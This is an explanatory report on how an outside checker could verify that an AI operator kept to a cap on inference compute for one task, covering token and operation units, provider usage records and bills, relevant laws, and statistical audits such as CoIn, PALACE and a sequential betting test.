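# Verifying How Much Inference Compute an AI System Spent on a Task

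## What must be shown to verify a cap on one task

Inference is the use of a trained AI model to respond to a request from a person or a program. The amount of computation varies enormously, because a model can answer in a sentence or work for hours, making hundreds of calls to itself and to other software. A cap on inference compute limits how much computation a model may use on one task. A company may want a cap to control its bill, and a contest organiser may want one so that every entrant has the same limit. Governments that agree to restrain AI may want to include a cap in their agreement, and each would then need a way to check whether the others complied.

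The *operator* is the party that runs the model and the machines. The *checker* is the outside party (a customer, an auditor, a regulator or another government) that wants to know whether the operator kept to the cap. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call these parties the prover and the verifier, terms they took from computer security. A *task* is one assignment, from the request to the final answer, including every model call. The *cap* is the most computation the task may use, in some stated unit. Many of a task's calls do not exist yet when someone sets the cap. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, give the example of a user who authorises two calls, one to draft a summary and one to check it, after which the software that drives the model adds a third.

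### Enforcing a cap and verifying it

Software enforces a cap by stopping the job when a running count reaches the limit. To verify the cap, an outsider must be able to confirm that the limit held. Commercial services already enforce caps. In *Budgets*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, Avilla (2026) capped an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search) at $0.10 and asked it for a market survey. Anthropic's platform adds up the token costs of the whole session at public list prices, including the costs of any helper agents, and pauses the session at the limit. The agent stopped at $0.12 because the platform checks the total between requests and lets the request that exceeds the cap finish. Avilla then raised the cap to $5.00, and the agent resumed where it had stopped and completed the survey for $1.83.

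Everything in that example worked as designed, but a checker could still conclude very little from it. Anthropic kept the count, and the account holder raised the ceiling fiftyfold halfway through and could have removed it. The budget also covers only one session, so someone who splits a job across two sessions gets two budgets. Docker, whose tools developers use to package and run software, documents similar gaps in the limits of its own agent program. The counters are held in memory and reset to zero when the server restarts, even if the old conversation resumes, and the limits do not cover work that runs in an external program.

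Some limits are only advisory. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token allowance for a whole task as a "soft hint, not a hard cap". The model receives the allowance as a countdown and uses it to pace itself. There is also a hard limit on output, but it applies to each request separately, and a task may contain any number of requests.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) separates verification from enforcement and from a third function of governance, monitoring, which gives visibility into how someone is using the machines. The difference between the first two matters because an operator can enforce a cap perfectly but be unable to convince anyone that it held, while a checker with good evidence may learn of an overrun only after the task has ended.

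### How a language model spends computation

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) divides this work into two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chip processes the entire prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results in the key-value cache. This phase consists mainly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. During decode, the model generates its output one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything in the cache. The chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory at every step, so much of the arithmetic hardware is idle while waiting for data. Input and output tokens therefore use the hardware quite differently, even though they pass through the same parameters.

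Users do not see all of the output. Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that these reasoning tokens are not visible through the company's API, although they take up space in the model's context window and OpenAI bills for them. They can make up most of the output. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, measured 25 to 46 hidden reasoning tokens for each answer token across four OpenAI models of that time.

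Agents complicate the count further because their software usually resends the whole conversation with every call. The operator can avoid recomputing the old part by reusing the cache. Du and colleagues therefore split the usage of one call into five numbers: prompt tokens processed afresh, prompt tokens read from the cache, tokens written to the cache, reasoning tokens, and returned tokens.

### Five units for a cap

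Tokens are the most familiar unit, but a cap in tokens needs a rule for which tokens count. Anthropic's documentation gives an example of a three-step task in which the model generates 15,000 tokens and reads 4,000 tokens of tool results. The task budget counts these 19,000 tokens. The customer's software keeps resending the history, so it sends about 20,820 tokens of input in total, and a rule that counted all input and output would give about 35,800. The same work would be within a 25,000-token cap under the first rule and well over it under the second.

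Even a settled token count does not determine how much computation was used, because a token from a large model takes more computation than a token from a small one. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tokens as "workload units, not universal compute units".

Arithmetic operations, the individual multiplications and additions, are a more direct measure of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, distinguish the operations that the chip executes from those that the model's algorithm requires. The two counts can differ greatly for legitimate reasons. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an operator declares a training run at 10^25 operations although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they recomputed some results to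 save memory. A cap on operations therefore has to specify which of the two counts it limits.

Chip time, measured in chip-seconds, is easy to record. It limits how much computation the task could have used only if the checker knows which chip ran and how fast it can go. Operators also serve many requests on one chip at once, so someone must decide what share of each second to count toward the task.

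Energy use depends on physical work, but the energy used per token can change even within one answer. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reran four model configurations with output limits of up to 128,000 tokens. Energy per token rose by a factor of 2.0 to 4.9 between the first 8,000 tokens and the last, because the cache grows, each token may need more data from it, and the chip can serve fewer requests at once.

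Customers see their usage in dollars, and the seller sets the price per token. At the prices Sun and colleagues listed in 2025, $60 bought a million reasoning tokens from OpenAI's o1 and 100,000 from o1-pro. A seller can therefore change how much compute a dollar cap allows by changing its prices, with no change to the hardware.

### A worked example

Suppose the cap is 1,000,000 tokens, and the model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, with 8 billion of them. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, uses the standard estimate of 2 operations per active parameter per token. The factor is 2 because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Counting every token that the model processes or generates once, the cap comes to

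2 × 8,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations.

NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, has a peak rate of 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number formats common in AI work. At that rate it would use the whole allowance in 51 seconds. Chips seldom run at their peak, and at 30% utilisation the same work would take about 170 seconds.

The 30% is an assumption, and the real figure depends on the phase of the work. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyses a case on another NVIDIA chip, the H20, where generating tokens for 64 sequences at once uses only 12% of peak arithmetic, even with memory traffic at 80% of its limit. The peak itself depends on the number format. Kimpson and colleagues give the A100's peak for 8-bit integers as 624 trillion operations a second.

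| How the A100 runs | Time for 1.6 × 10^16 operations |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integers, at peak | 26 seconds |
| 16-bit, at peak | 51 seconds |
| 16-bit, at 30% of peak | about 170 seconds |
| 16-bit, at 12% of peak | about 430 seconds |

A measurement in seconds gives only a loose upper limit on tokens. A checker who knows only that one A100 worked on the task for 170 seconds can rule out a total above about 3.3 million tokens, the most the chip could process in that time at its 16-bit peak. If the operator might have switched to 8-bit arithmetic, this limit doubles.

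The rule of 2 operations is approximate too. It omits part of the attention mechanism, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it, and that part grows with the length of the text. Cankaya estimates that the omitted operations equal those of the model's feed-forward layers (usually the bulk of its parameters) when the context is roughly three times the model's internal width. For a typical 8-billion-parameter model, which is about 4,000 wide, that is about 12,000 tokens. Processing a million tokens in many short calls would take close to 1.6 × 10^16 operations, but processing them as one unbroken text with ordinary full attention would take more than ten times as many.

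### Accuracy and completeness

Suppose the operator in this example declares 900,000 tokens when the true total is 1,300,000. The operator may have listed every call but understated the tokens they used. This is a failure of *accuracy*, because the reported figure does not match the computation behind the recorded work. Or the operator may have correctly reported calls totaling 900,000 tokens and omitted another call that used 400,000. That record is accurate but lacks *completeness*, since it does not include all the computation for the task. Better metering of the declared work (the 900,000 tokens) will not reveal the undeclared work (the 400,000).

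Nuclear inspectors draw the same distinction. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Information collection and evaluation* describes how the agency compares a state's declarations with other information and follows up on their "correctness and completeness". Completeness drew new attention in the 1990s. According to the US Department of Energy (2021), the agency uncovered Iraq's covert weapons programme in 1991, and its board reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards should verify both properties.

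Baker and colleagues build their framework for AI on this division. Its goals include confirming that operators describe their declared uses accurately and that no undeclared uses exist, in known or hidden data centres. An operator who wants to cheat will target the check that is easiest to beat, so the whole arrangement is roughly as strong as its weakest check. However, Baker and colleagues add that small violations can combine, which matters for a cap. An operator that understates its declared work by 10% and also hides a modest extra call may pass two tolerant checks and still break the limit.

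Completeness also depends on where the task begins and ends. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes counting every operation that could have contributed to an output, including operations on other chips that supplied data, and accounting for data that enters the system from outside. Without such a rule, an operator could use a million tokens on a problem, paste the resulting notes into a new request, and report only the compute used for the new request.

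All this is harder for a single task because it uses so little compute. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for months. A thousand A100s running for two months supply about 30 million times the 170 chip-seconds in the example. Baker and colleagues expect that small deployments could go undetected within the margin of error of physical sensors.

### Which way the count is wrong

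Most work on checking token counts aims to protect customers from overbilling. Sun and colleagues model a provider that profits by reporting more tokens and calls than it used. In one of their remedies, the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint, to its hidden tokens, so that it cannot later bill for tokens it has no record of. Verifying a cap, however, requires detecting a count that is too low. An operator that generated 1,300,000 tokens and committed to only 900,000 of them would pass this check, because every token it reported exists.

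Padding also affects a customer differently from someone checking a cap. Sun and colleagues warn that a provider may fill the hidden reasoning with repetition to raise the bill, which costs the customer money. This filler doesn't harm the checker if the operator counts it honestly, because it uses up the allowance.

An operator that bills a customer for tokens loses revenue if it leaves some off the bill, which gives the checker some protection against underreporting. That protection is missing when the operator runs the task for itself, or when the customer and operator both want the total to look small.

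Physical measurement can suit the checker's purpose better. Kimpson and colleagues use a one-sided test. Hidden work can only add to the energy a machine draws, so only a reading above what the declared work could explain is suspicious. The test also assumes that the declared work really ran. An operator could defeat it by declaring a large harmless job, skipping it, and using the energy for something else. Over-reporting a task's compute is therefore not always harmless, because it can hide other work.

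Du and colleagues' audit checks for both duplicate and missing calls. They point out that a bill can charge twice for one genuine call and omit another, yet still have a total that adds up. Their protocol requires exactly one receipt, a signed record of the call and its usage, for each call that a provider accepted. The audit can detect an omitted call only if someone submits evidence of it.

### Kinds of evidence

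A checker who relies on provider records and bills must trust the operator most, because the operator does the counting. Statistical audits of hidden tokens compare those counts with what an outsider would expect, but the counts still come from the operator. Signed receipts prevent the operator from quietly changing a figure later, but it can still sign a wrong figure or issue no receipt. With attestation, a key inside the chip signs a statement about which hardware and software started, which shifts much of the trust to the chip's maker. A counter in the chip would measure the work directly if the operator could not alter the reading. A power meter outside the machine requires even less trust in the operator, because its readings don't pass through any chip or software the operator controls. A checker who re-runs recorded work, or demands a cryptographic proof of it, needs almost no trust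 in the operator for that work. None of these methods covers work outside the record. For that, the checker needs compute accounting, which compares declared work with everything the chips did or could have done.

The order is roughly reversed for readiness. Ansari rates cloud billing records as usable today, although each provider's records cover only its own services and miss machines that companies run on their own premises. Ansari rates on-chip counting of operations as still needing research and development. Baker and colleagues also list whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, none of which requires a meter. They doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would work well against small deployments, because so few people need to take part in one.

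## Provider usage records and bills

When a customer calls a commercial model over the internet, the provider returns token counts with the answer and later issues usage reports and an invoice. These figures are self-reported, since the provider also runs the model, but they exist for nearly every paid call and take almost no effort to collect.

### The usage fields

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report input, output and reasoning tokens, but they define these categories differently. One provider may also use several names for the same category. OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* lists `prompt_tokens` and `completion_tokens` for the older interface and `input_tokens` and `output_tokens` for the newer one, Responses.

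| | OpenAI (Responses) | Anthropic | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | `input_tokens` | `input_tokens` | `promptTokenCount` |
| Input read from the cache | part of the input count | separate from the input count | part of the input count |
| Output | `output_tokens` | `output_tokens` | `candidatesTokenCount` |
| Reasoning | part of the output count, also itemised | part of the output count, also itemised | separate, in `thoughtsTokenCount` |

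These differences can change a total several times over. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* shows the usage from a three-request conversation about a novel. For the second request, it lists 1,062 input tokens and another 3,546 read from the cache, for a total of 4,608. Someone who copied only the `input_tokens` field would record less than a quarter of that. Before the third request, the customer changed a setting that made the cached copy unusable, so the model processed the same 3,546 tokens again.

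Providers differ in whether they include reasoning tokens in the output count. In another of Anthropic's examples, 312 of the 348 output tokens are thinking tokens, so adding the two figures would count the thinking twice. With Gemini, the two figures have to be added. A post on Google's developer forum, *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, shows a call with 15 prompt tokens, 18 completion tokens and a total of 175. The other 142 tokens are presumably hidden reasoning, which that interface did not itemise.

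Usage records sometimes omit the reasoning token count. Google's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference* defines this field as the actual number of tokens the model used for reasoning. *Batch Prediction* reports that the field was missing from the results of a batch job on a Gemini 3.1 model, although every response carried a marker that the model had been thinking. The user therefore could not stop the job at a preset budget. *Gemini-3.1-pro-preview* reports that the field was missing at the low thinking setting but present at medium and high. Each report comes from a single user, and Google may since have fixed both faults. But software that treats a missing field as zero will undercount, so a job can exceed its cap undetected. The bill can be more complete than the usage record. *Gemini-3-flash-preview* describes a bill about 50 times higher than expected, which the user traced to thinking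 tokens that an outdated software library had not reported.

Providers hide the reasoning text whose tokens they count. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the customer receives either a summary of the reasoning or an empty field, which is the default on the newest models. A different model writes the summary. Anthropic charges for the original thinking tokens but not for the summary, so the billed total omits the small amount of inference used to write it. OpenAI's "pro" mode has the model do more work on a hard request, and OpenAI adds up the tokens from all the work behind the final answer. The customer receives this total but cannot independently count the steps.

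### Usage and cost reports

Account holders can also download usage totals over time. OpenAI reports input tokens, output tokens and the number of model requests for each time interval. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* reports token use by the minute, hour or day, and customers can group it by model, workspace or API key (the credential a program uses to call the service). It reports costs only by the day. Anthropic replaced this interface with a newer one on 29 October 2026, though the old one still works. The new one can also separate usage by the person or service account behind each request, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Google Cloud customers can export itemised charges to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

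These reports have no standard category for individual tasks. A customer who wants a total for one task can run it under an API key or workspace used for nothing else. Even then, the checker must trust that no part of the task ran under another key or account, or on another company's model.

The reports also have gaps that their publishers acknowledge. For organisations on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, the usage report leaves out several products, including text chats and the coding tool Claude Code when it runs on a developer's own machine. The cost report includes usage-based charges for those products, but not usage that a fixed seat fee covers. Anthropic warns that the two reports cannot be reconciled for these customers. A checker who looks the morning after a task may also get a provisional number. Anthropic's *Get started with the Claude Enterprise Analytics API* explains that values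 can change for up to 30 days as late records arrive, and advises customers who need invoice-quality totals to wait that long.

Access is also a problem if the checker is not the customer, because downloading the reports requires an administrator's key. The account holder could edit the file before passing it on. To rule out edits, the checker would have to query the provider directly or insist on records that the provider has signed.

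### What a customer can check alone

The customer's own software can log every request, every answer and the time each took. The number of requests is the easiest to compare, because the customer knows how many it sent and OpenAI's report gives the number received. A mismatch would reveal a lost or duplicated record, but comparing the counts would not detect extra model calls that the provider made internally to answer one request.

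Keeping complete logs takes some care. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered traces of each request from both the customer's software and Anthropic's servers. Only the traces from the customer's software give the customer a record made on its own machines. In November, Anthropic began testing a feature that keeps the conversation on the server, so each new request contains only the latest messages. A customer who uses it must reconstruct the earlier messages to know what the model read.

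A customer who has a log can recount the tokens in the visible text. OpenAI publishes a tokenizer, tiktoken, that runs on the customer's own computer. For Claude models, Anthropic directs customers to its token-counting service, so the recount also comes from Anthropic. The tokenizer that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text, so a recount with the older one would make accurate figures look inflated. The new tokenizer also makes any existing token cap tighter, since a million new tokens hold only about as much text as 770,000 old ones.

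A customer's recount will seldom match the provider's count exactly, because the provider may add instructions the customer never sees, and OpenAI includes some invisible formatting tokens in the output. The larger problem is that the customer can see little of the output. In Anthropic's example, the customer could recount about 36 of the 348 output tokens and would have to accept the provider's count for the other 312.

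Timing gives a rough check on the hidden part. Suppose a model normally generates 100 tokens a second, and a call that took 30 seconds reports 900 tokens. Those tokens account for 9 seconds. In the other 21, the model could have generated about 2,100 more, or the call could have been waiting in a queue, reading a long prompt or running a web search. A quick answer doesn't rule out extra computation, because a provider can run several attempts in parallel and return the best. Speeds also vary for the same model. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2, for example, that generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second. A long delay is a reason to investigate, and statistical tests of reported counts try to learn more from this kind of indirect evidence.

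Finally, the customer can check the log against the invoice. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a call with 25 input and 348 output tokens should cost about 0.7 cents. If the invoice matches, the provider has applied its prices correctly to its own token counts. Those counts could still be wrong, because the invoice would match the log whether the model actually generated 312 thinking tokens or 3,000.

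### When the count and the bill agree

Bhati and Sisodia (2026), in *AI Observability for Developer Productivity Tools*, built a dashboard that tracks what software developers spend on AI. It had previously estimated token counts by dividing the number of characters in the prompt by four and assuming 500 tokens for every answer. They replaced these estimates with counts from the usage fields, then compared those counts with the providers' billing dashboards over 47 code review requests. The counts for Claude and Gemini matched exactly.

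Only 40 of the 47 requests had provider bills, 28 for Claude and 12 for Gemini, because the other seven ran on local models. Bhati and Sisodia checked the token counts for those seven against tiktoken instead and found differences of less than 3%. Their abstract puts the variance between the cost of a review and provider billing at under 2%, while their detailed results report exact matches.

The usage field and the billing dashboard both come from the same provider's accounting, so comparing them would not provide independent confirmation even with a larger sample. If a model generated 1,300 tokens and the provider's meter recorded 900, both would show 900, and the variance would be 0%. The comparison does rule out some ordinary mistakes, such as the provider billing a call twice or a tool reading the wrong field. Testing the meter itself would require a measurement that did not come from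 the provider. The check against tiktoken came closer to that, but it was possible only because the models ran on the researchers' own machine.

A provider's figures can still reveal an error when they contradict each other. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a study by the AI developer Nous Research using prices collected in July 2025, set out to measure how many tokens different models use for reasoning, but the reported counts were often unusable. Anthropic's models returned the length of the condensed reasoning shown to the customer instead of the length of the original. Some other models reported more reasoning tokens than the whole response contained, which is impossible.

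Nous Research instead estimated reasoning tokens by subtracting the visible answer's estimated tokens, at 3.1 characters per token, from the billed output tokens. For a response billed at 1,000 tokens with a 620-character answer, this gives 200 answer tokens and 800 reasoning tokens. The method corrects the split between answer and reasoning tokens but assumes that the billed total is right. Nous Research also reached most of the models through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers, so some of the inconsistencies may have arisen there rather than with the model's developer.

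On 27 May 2026, Anthropic added the `thinking_tokens` field, which counts the original reasoning and, according to Anthropic, never exceeds the output total. This resolves the specific complaint about Claude, at least for customers who call Anthropic directly. The reports of missing counts on Gemini 3.1 models suggest that the wider problem continued after the 2025 study. Even when a field is well defined, the provider does the counting, and nobody else can read the text to check it.

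### Hardware and operations

Customers of a hosted model know even less about the machines. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested whether pairs of OpenAI models would independently turn the same clinical-trial rules into matching code. Scientific conferences commonly ask authors to state the computing resources they used. Maji could report 3,494 requests, about 5.44 million tokens and a cost of about $5, but could not observe the type of chip, the hours of chip time or how fully the provider used the hardware.

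The token total cannot fill that gap, because OpenAI does not publish the size of these models. At 2 operations per active parameter per token, 5.44 million tokens would take about 8.7 × 10^16 operations on a model with 8 billion active parameters, and ten times as many on one with 80 billion. A customer would also have to rely on the provider's own figures for how many input tokens it processed and how many it read from a cache.

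### Dollars as a unit

An invoice has some value as evidence because the buyer and seller both keep a copy and usually have conflicting interests, so neither can easily change the amount afterwards. But it shows only what the seller charged, and prices change. On 7 October 2026, Anthropic halved the price of cached input for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from $0.20 to $0.10 per million tokens. From that day, an agent that rereads a long history at every step could do more work under the same dollar cap. The amount alone also doesn't show what kind of work the model did. With Claude Fable 5.2, $40 buys a million output tokens at normal speed, half a million in fast mode, or five million tokens of uncached input.

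Some computation costs the customer nothing. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for requests that its systems refuse before the model produces any output, though screening those requests takes computation. In September, it resumed charging for refusals in three categories. Invoices from August and October could therefore differ for identical work.

Other payments have no token count attached. Bhati and Sisodia's dashboard displayed $34.80 in AI spending, of which $20 was a flat monthly subscription to the coding tool Cursor that they had to enter by hand. Credits are even less directly tied to tokens. In 2025 the agent service Manus sold 1,900 credits a month for $19, which Sun and colleagues describe as enough for two or three complex tasks. A dollar cap also has to specify whether it uses list or discounted prices, since Anthropic's Enterprise export gives both. When an AI company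 runs its own model for its own purposes, there may be no invoice.

### Legal duties to keep usage records

None of the main AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union requires an operator to record or report how much inference compute it spent on a task. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It uses compute only to define which models are covered, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Under either law, an operator that exceeded a cap on inference compute, even a thousandfold, would not have to report it unless it was also a safety incident.

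Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the law focuses on safety frameworks and incident reports, the audits will probably check mainly whether developers follow their safety commitments. An audit might cover inference compute use if the developer's own framework promised to limit it.

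The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computation used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. For high-risk systems, it also requires automatic event logs so that people can trace malfunctions and risks, but these logs don't have to include tokens or operations. The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act comes closest to covering inference compute, with a documentation form that includes the number of operations a model uses for inference on a benchmark task and the hardware used for the test. This could help a regulator convert tokens into operations for a known model, but the regulator would still depend on the operator for the token count.

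## Statistical audits of reported token counts

Researchers published three methods for auditing reported token counts in 2025, designed to catch providers that overcharge. CoIn has the provider seal a record of its hidden reasoning and examines samples from it. PALACE predicts the length of the reasoning from the question and the answer. A test from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems adds up small discrepancies over many requests. A checker enforcing a cap needs to know whether any of these methods could also detect underreported counts.

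### CoIn: a sealed record of hidden reasoning

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted third party as the auditor. The auditor sees the prompt, the answer and the reported token counts, but not the full reasoning text, which providers hide partly so that competitors cannot train on it. Instead, the provider supplies embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), computed with a model the auditor chooses.

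The provider must first commit to what it claims to have generated. It does this with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same string. The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider cuts the reasoning into blocks of 256 tokens and computes an embedding for each token and each block.
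2. For every token, it joins the token's embedding to that of its block and hashes the pair. The result is a leaf of the tree, so each token has one leaf.
3. It hashes the leaves two at a time, then hashes those results two at a time, and continues until a single hash remains. It sends this hash, the root, to the auditor.
4. The auditor picks tokens at random. The provider reveals their embeddings and the neighbouring hashes on the way up the tree, and the auditor recomputes the root.

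For 1,000 tokens, the provider fills the tree up to 1,024 leaves by repeating the last one. Checking one token then takes ten neighbouring hashes, since 2^10 = 1,024. If the provider altered a token after sending the root, the recomputed root would not match. If it billed for 1,000 tokens but built the tree from 600, the leaves for the other 400 would all be copies of the 600th.

A provider could still fill the tree with junk, so CoIn also scores the content. In each sampled block, the provider reveals 10% of the tokens. One small neural network scores how well these tokens fit the block, and another scores how well the block fits the final answer. The auditor starts with 30% of the blocks. If their scores are too low, it adds one block at a time until the scores pass or no blocks are left. A provider that never passes is suspected of inflating the count, and the customer can ask it to disclose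 the reasoning.

Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model whose reasoning text is public. They held out 1,000 test examples from each of five datasets, which covered medicine, programming, mathematics and general problems. The fake tokens they added ranged from random vocabulary to reasoning written for other questions. With three fake tokens for every genuine one, CoIn's better detector detected up to 94.7% of the inflated records. When the provider forged only 10% of the tokens, the detection rate was 40.1%.

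The network that compares blocks with answers also wrongly flagged 12.1% of genuine reasoning examples, and the one that compares tokens with blocks wrongly flagged 17.1%. Sun and colleagues attribute some of these errors to stretches of real reasoning that don't contribute to the answer. An honest provider that fails the whole audit has to reveal the text it wanted to protect.

CoIn cannot detect a count that is too low, because the auditor samples only from what the operator put in the tree. The relevance scores would not expose an omission, since the remaining tokens are genuine, and the scores might even improve if the operator left out the dead ends. CoIn does not check for abrupt jumps between neighbouring blocks. An auditor could add that check, but an operator could still remove an entire abandoned attempt without leaving an obvious gap. The root is still useful to a checker because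 it stops the operator from changing its record after learning what other evidence the checker holds.

Another weakness of the relevance check affects caps. *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that a provider could generate the hidden tokens with a cheaper model and still pass. By the same reasoning, an operator could pass while using a larger model than it declared. The token count would be correct, but the task would have used more operations than the checker calculated from it.

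### PALACE: predicting the length of the reasoning

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes PALACE, an audit that does not require the provider to answer queries about each response. The provider helps only at the start, by releasing example questions with its model's full reasoning and answers. PALACE requires a guarantee that the provider's own model produced these examples. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues instead used public datasets of reasoning produced by DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it.

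They used the examples to train small language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, to estimate the number of reasoning tokens from the question and answer alone. After general training, a model practised on one field at a time by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which better guesses earn a higher reward:

reward = 1 − |predicted count − actual count| / actual count, with a minimum of 0.

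If the reasoning took 2,000 tokens, a guess of 1,500 scores 0.75 and a guess of 4,000 scores 0. During an audit, a separate classifier assigns each question to a field and selects the predictor for that field. PALACE puts a tolerance range around the prediction and flags reported counts outside it. A large discrepancy in the total or many flagged counts suggest that the provider is inflating its counts.

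These are the results for a predictor built on Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters:

| Field | Predictions within 33% of the actual count | Average error per response | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 87% | 18% | 6% |
| Mathematics | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Programming | 60% | 35% | 6% |
| Medicine | 59% | 34% | 14% |

The totals are more accurate than the individual predictions because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. These figures measure how well PALACE predicts length, not how often it caught cheating providers, so they can't be compared directly with CoIn's 94.7%.

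PALACE is the easiest of the three methods to use for a cap, because it can flag a reported count that is too low as well as one that is too high. However, its tolerance range is wide. Suppose a response took 1,300 reasoning tokens and the operator reports 900. Even if PALACE predicted exactly 1,300, a tolerance of 33% would accept the false count, because it allows anything down to 871. The same tolerance would flag about four in ten honest counts in mathematics, programming and medicine as too low or too high. A narrower range would catch more false counts but also flag more honest ones.

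Totals are more promising, because an operator that understated every call by 31% would stand out against an error of 6% or 7% in the total, provided that the task contained many calls and resembled the training examples. The error in the total depends heavily on the predictor and the field. With the smallest model that Wang and colleagues tried, it reached 56% in medicine. A checker would therefore have to measure the error again for the kind of work the task involves, using examples whose true length it knows.

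Better training cannot remove all of the uncertainty, because a model can reason at very different lengths about the same question. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright" was substantially longer than reasoning that began with "To" or "First". The difference remained when the researchers forced the model to begin its reasoning on each question with each of the four words, so the opening word itself affected the length. An auditor who sees only the question and the answer does not know which word the reasoning began with. The auditor also cannot tell whether the operator ran ten attempts and discarded nine, because the remaining answer may look the same as one from a single attempt.

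The reported token count for an unexpectedly long response may also be correct. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied providers that secretly make a model write more and then report the tokens correctly. It tested five ways of doing this, including a hidden instruction to the model. On four open models, each method made the average output more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.88 percentage points. Since the count is correct, a checker enforcing a cap can accept it.

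Chen and colleagues' audit sends each question twice, once as written and once with an added request that encourages a longer answer. A service that already stretches its answers lengthens them much less than one that does not. The audit detected 85.1% of the manipulation on average, with a false alarm rate below 2%, and it flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. It assumes that the reported counts are accurate, so it cannot detect false ones.

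### The Velasco test: adding up small discrepancies

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) addresses a narrower problem, the misreporting of token counts for text that the customer can see. A model's vocabulary usually allows several ways of splitting the same text into tokens. If a model generates "Morocco" as one token, the provider could claim that it generated "Mor", "oc" and "co" and charge for three tokens, and the customer would see the same word.

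In this method, the auditor needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. Anyone can get these for an open-weight model. For a private model, the provider would have to grant access to them, perhaps because a regulator required it.

For each request, the auditor sends a prompt and receives the text and the reported tokens. It then runs the model several times, allowing only tokens that spell out the same text, and notes how many tokens each run uses. This restriction distorts the probabilities, so the auditor weights the runs to correct for it. The result is an estimate of the average number of tokens the model would use for that text. The deviation, E, is then

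E = reported count − expected count.

If the expected count is 40.5 and the provider reports 43, the deviation E is 2.5. An honest provider will sometimes report more than the expected count and sometimes less, but its deviations should average zero.

The auditor combines the deviations in a running statistic, M. It starts at 1, and after each request the auditor updates it:

new M = old M × (1 + λE).

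λ (lambda) is a small positive number that sets how much each deviation changes M. The auditor flags the provider when M exceeds 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable probability of ever accusing an honest provider. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains statistics of this kind as the wealth of a gambler. The gambler starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the provider is over-reporting. If the provider is honest, E averages zero and every bet is fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at one dollar. Suppose the gambler stops if the wealth ever passes $20, and let p be the probability that this happens. The gambler then has at least $20 with probability p and no less than zero otherwise, so the expected wealth is at least 20p dollars. Since it cannot exceed one dollar in a fair game, p is at most 0.05.

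This result is called Ville's inequality. As *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains, it applies to the whole sequence at once. The auditor can therefore look at M after every request and stop at any time without raising the probability of a false alarm above 5%.

The argument depends on M never falling below zero, so the factor 1 + λE must never be negative for an honest provider. With λ = 0.1, an honest response 15 tokens shorter than expected would give a factor of −0.5, and the guarantee would fail. Velasco and colleagues therefore measured the deviations of honest outputs on 400 separate prompts and used 90% of the largest λ that kept the factor positive for all of these outputs. For a small Llama model, this gave λ = 0.07.

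With that setting, if a provider added exactly one token to every count, M would grow by a factor of 1.07 per request and pass 20, triggering the alarm, after 45 requests. If the provider added three tokens, the factor would be 1.21 and the alarm would come after 16 requests. Random variation in the deviations makes the actual number of requests less predictable.

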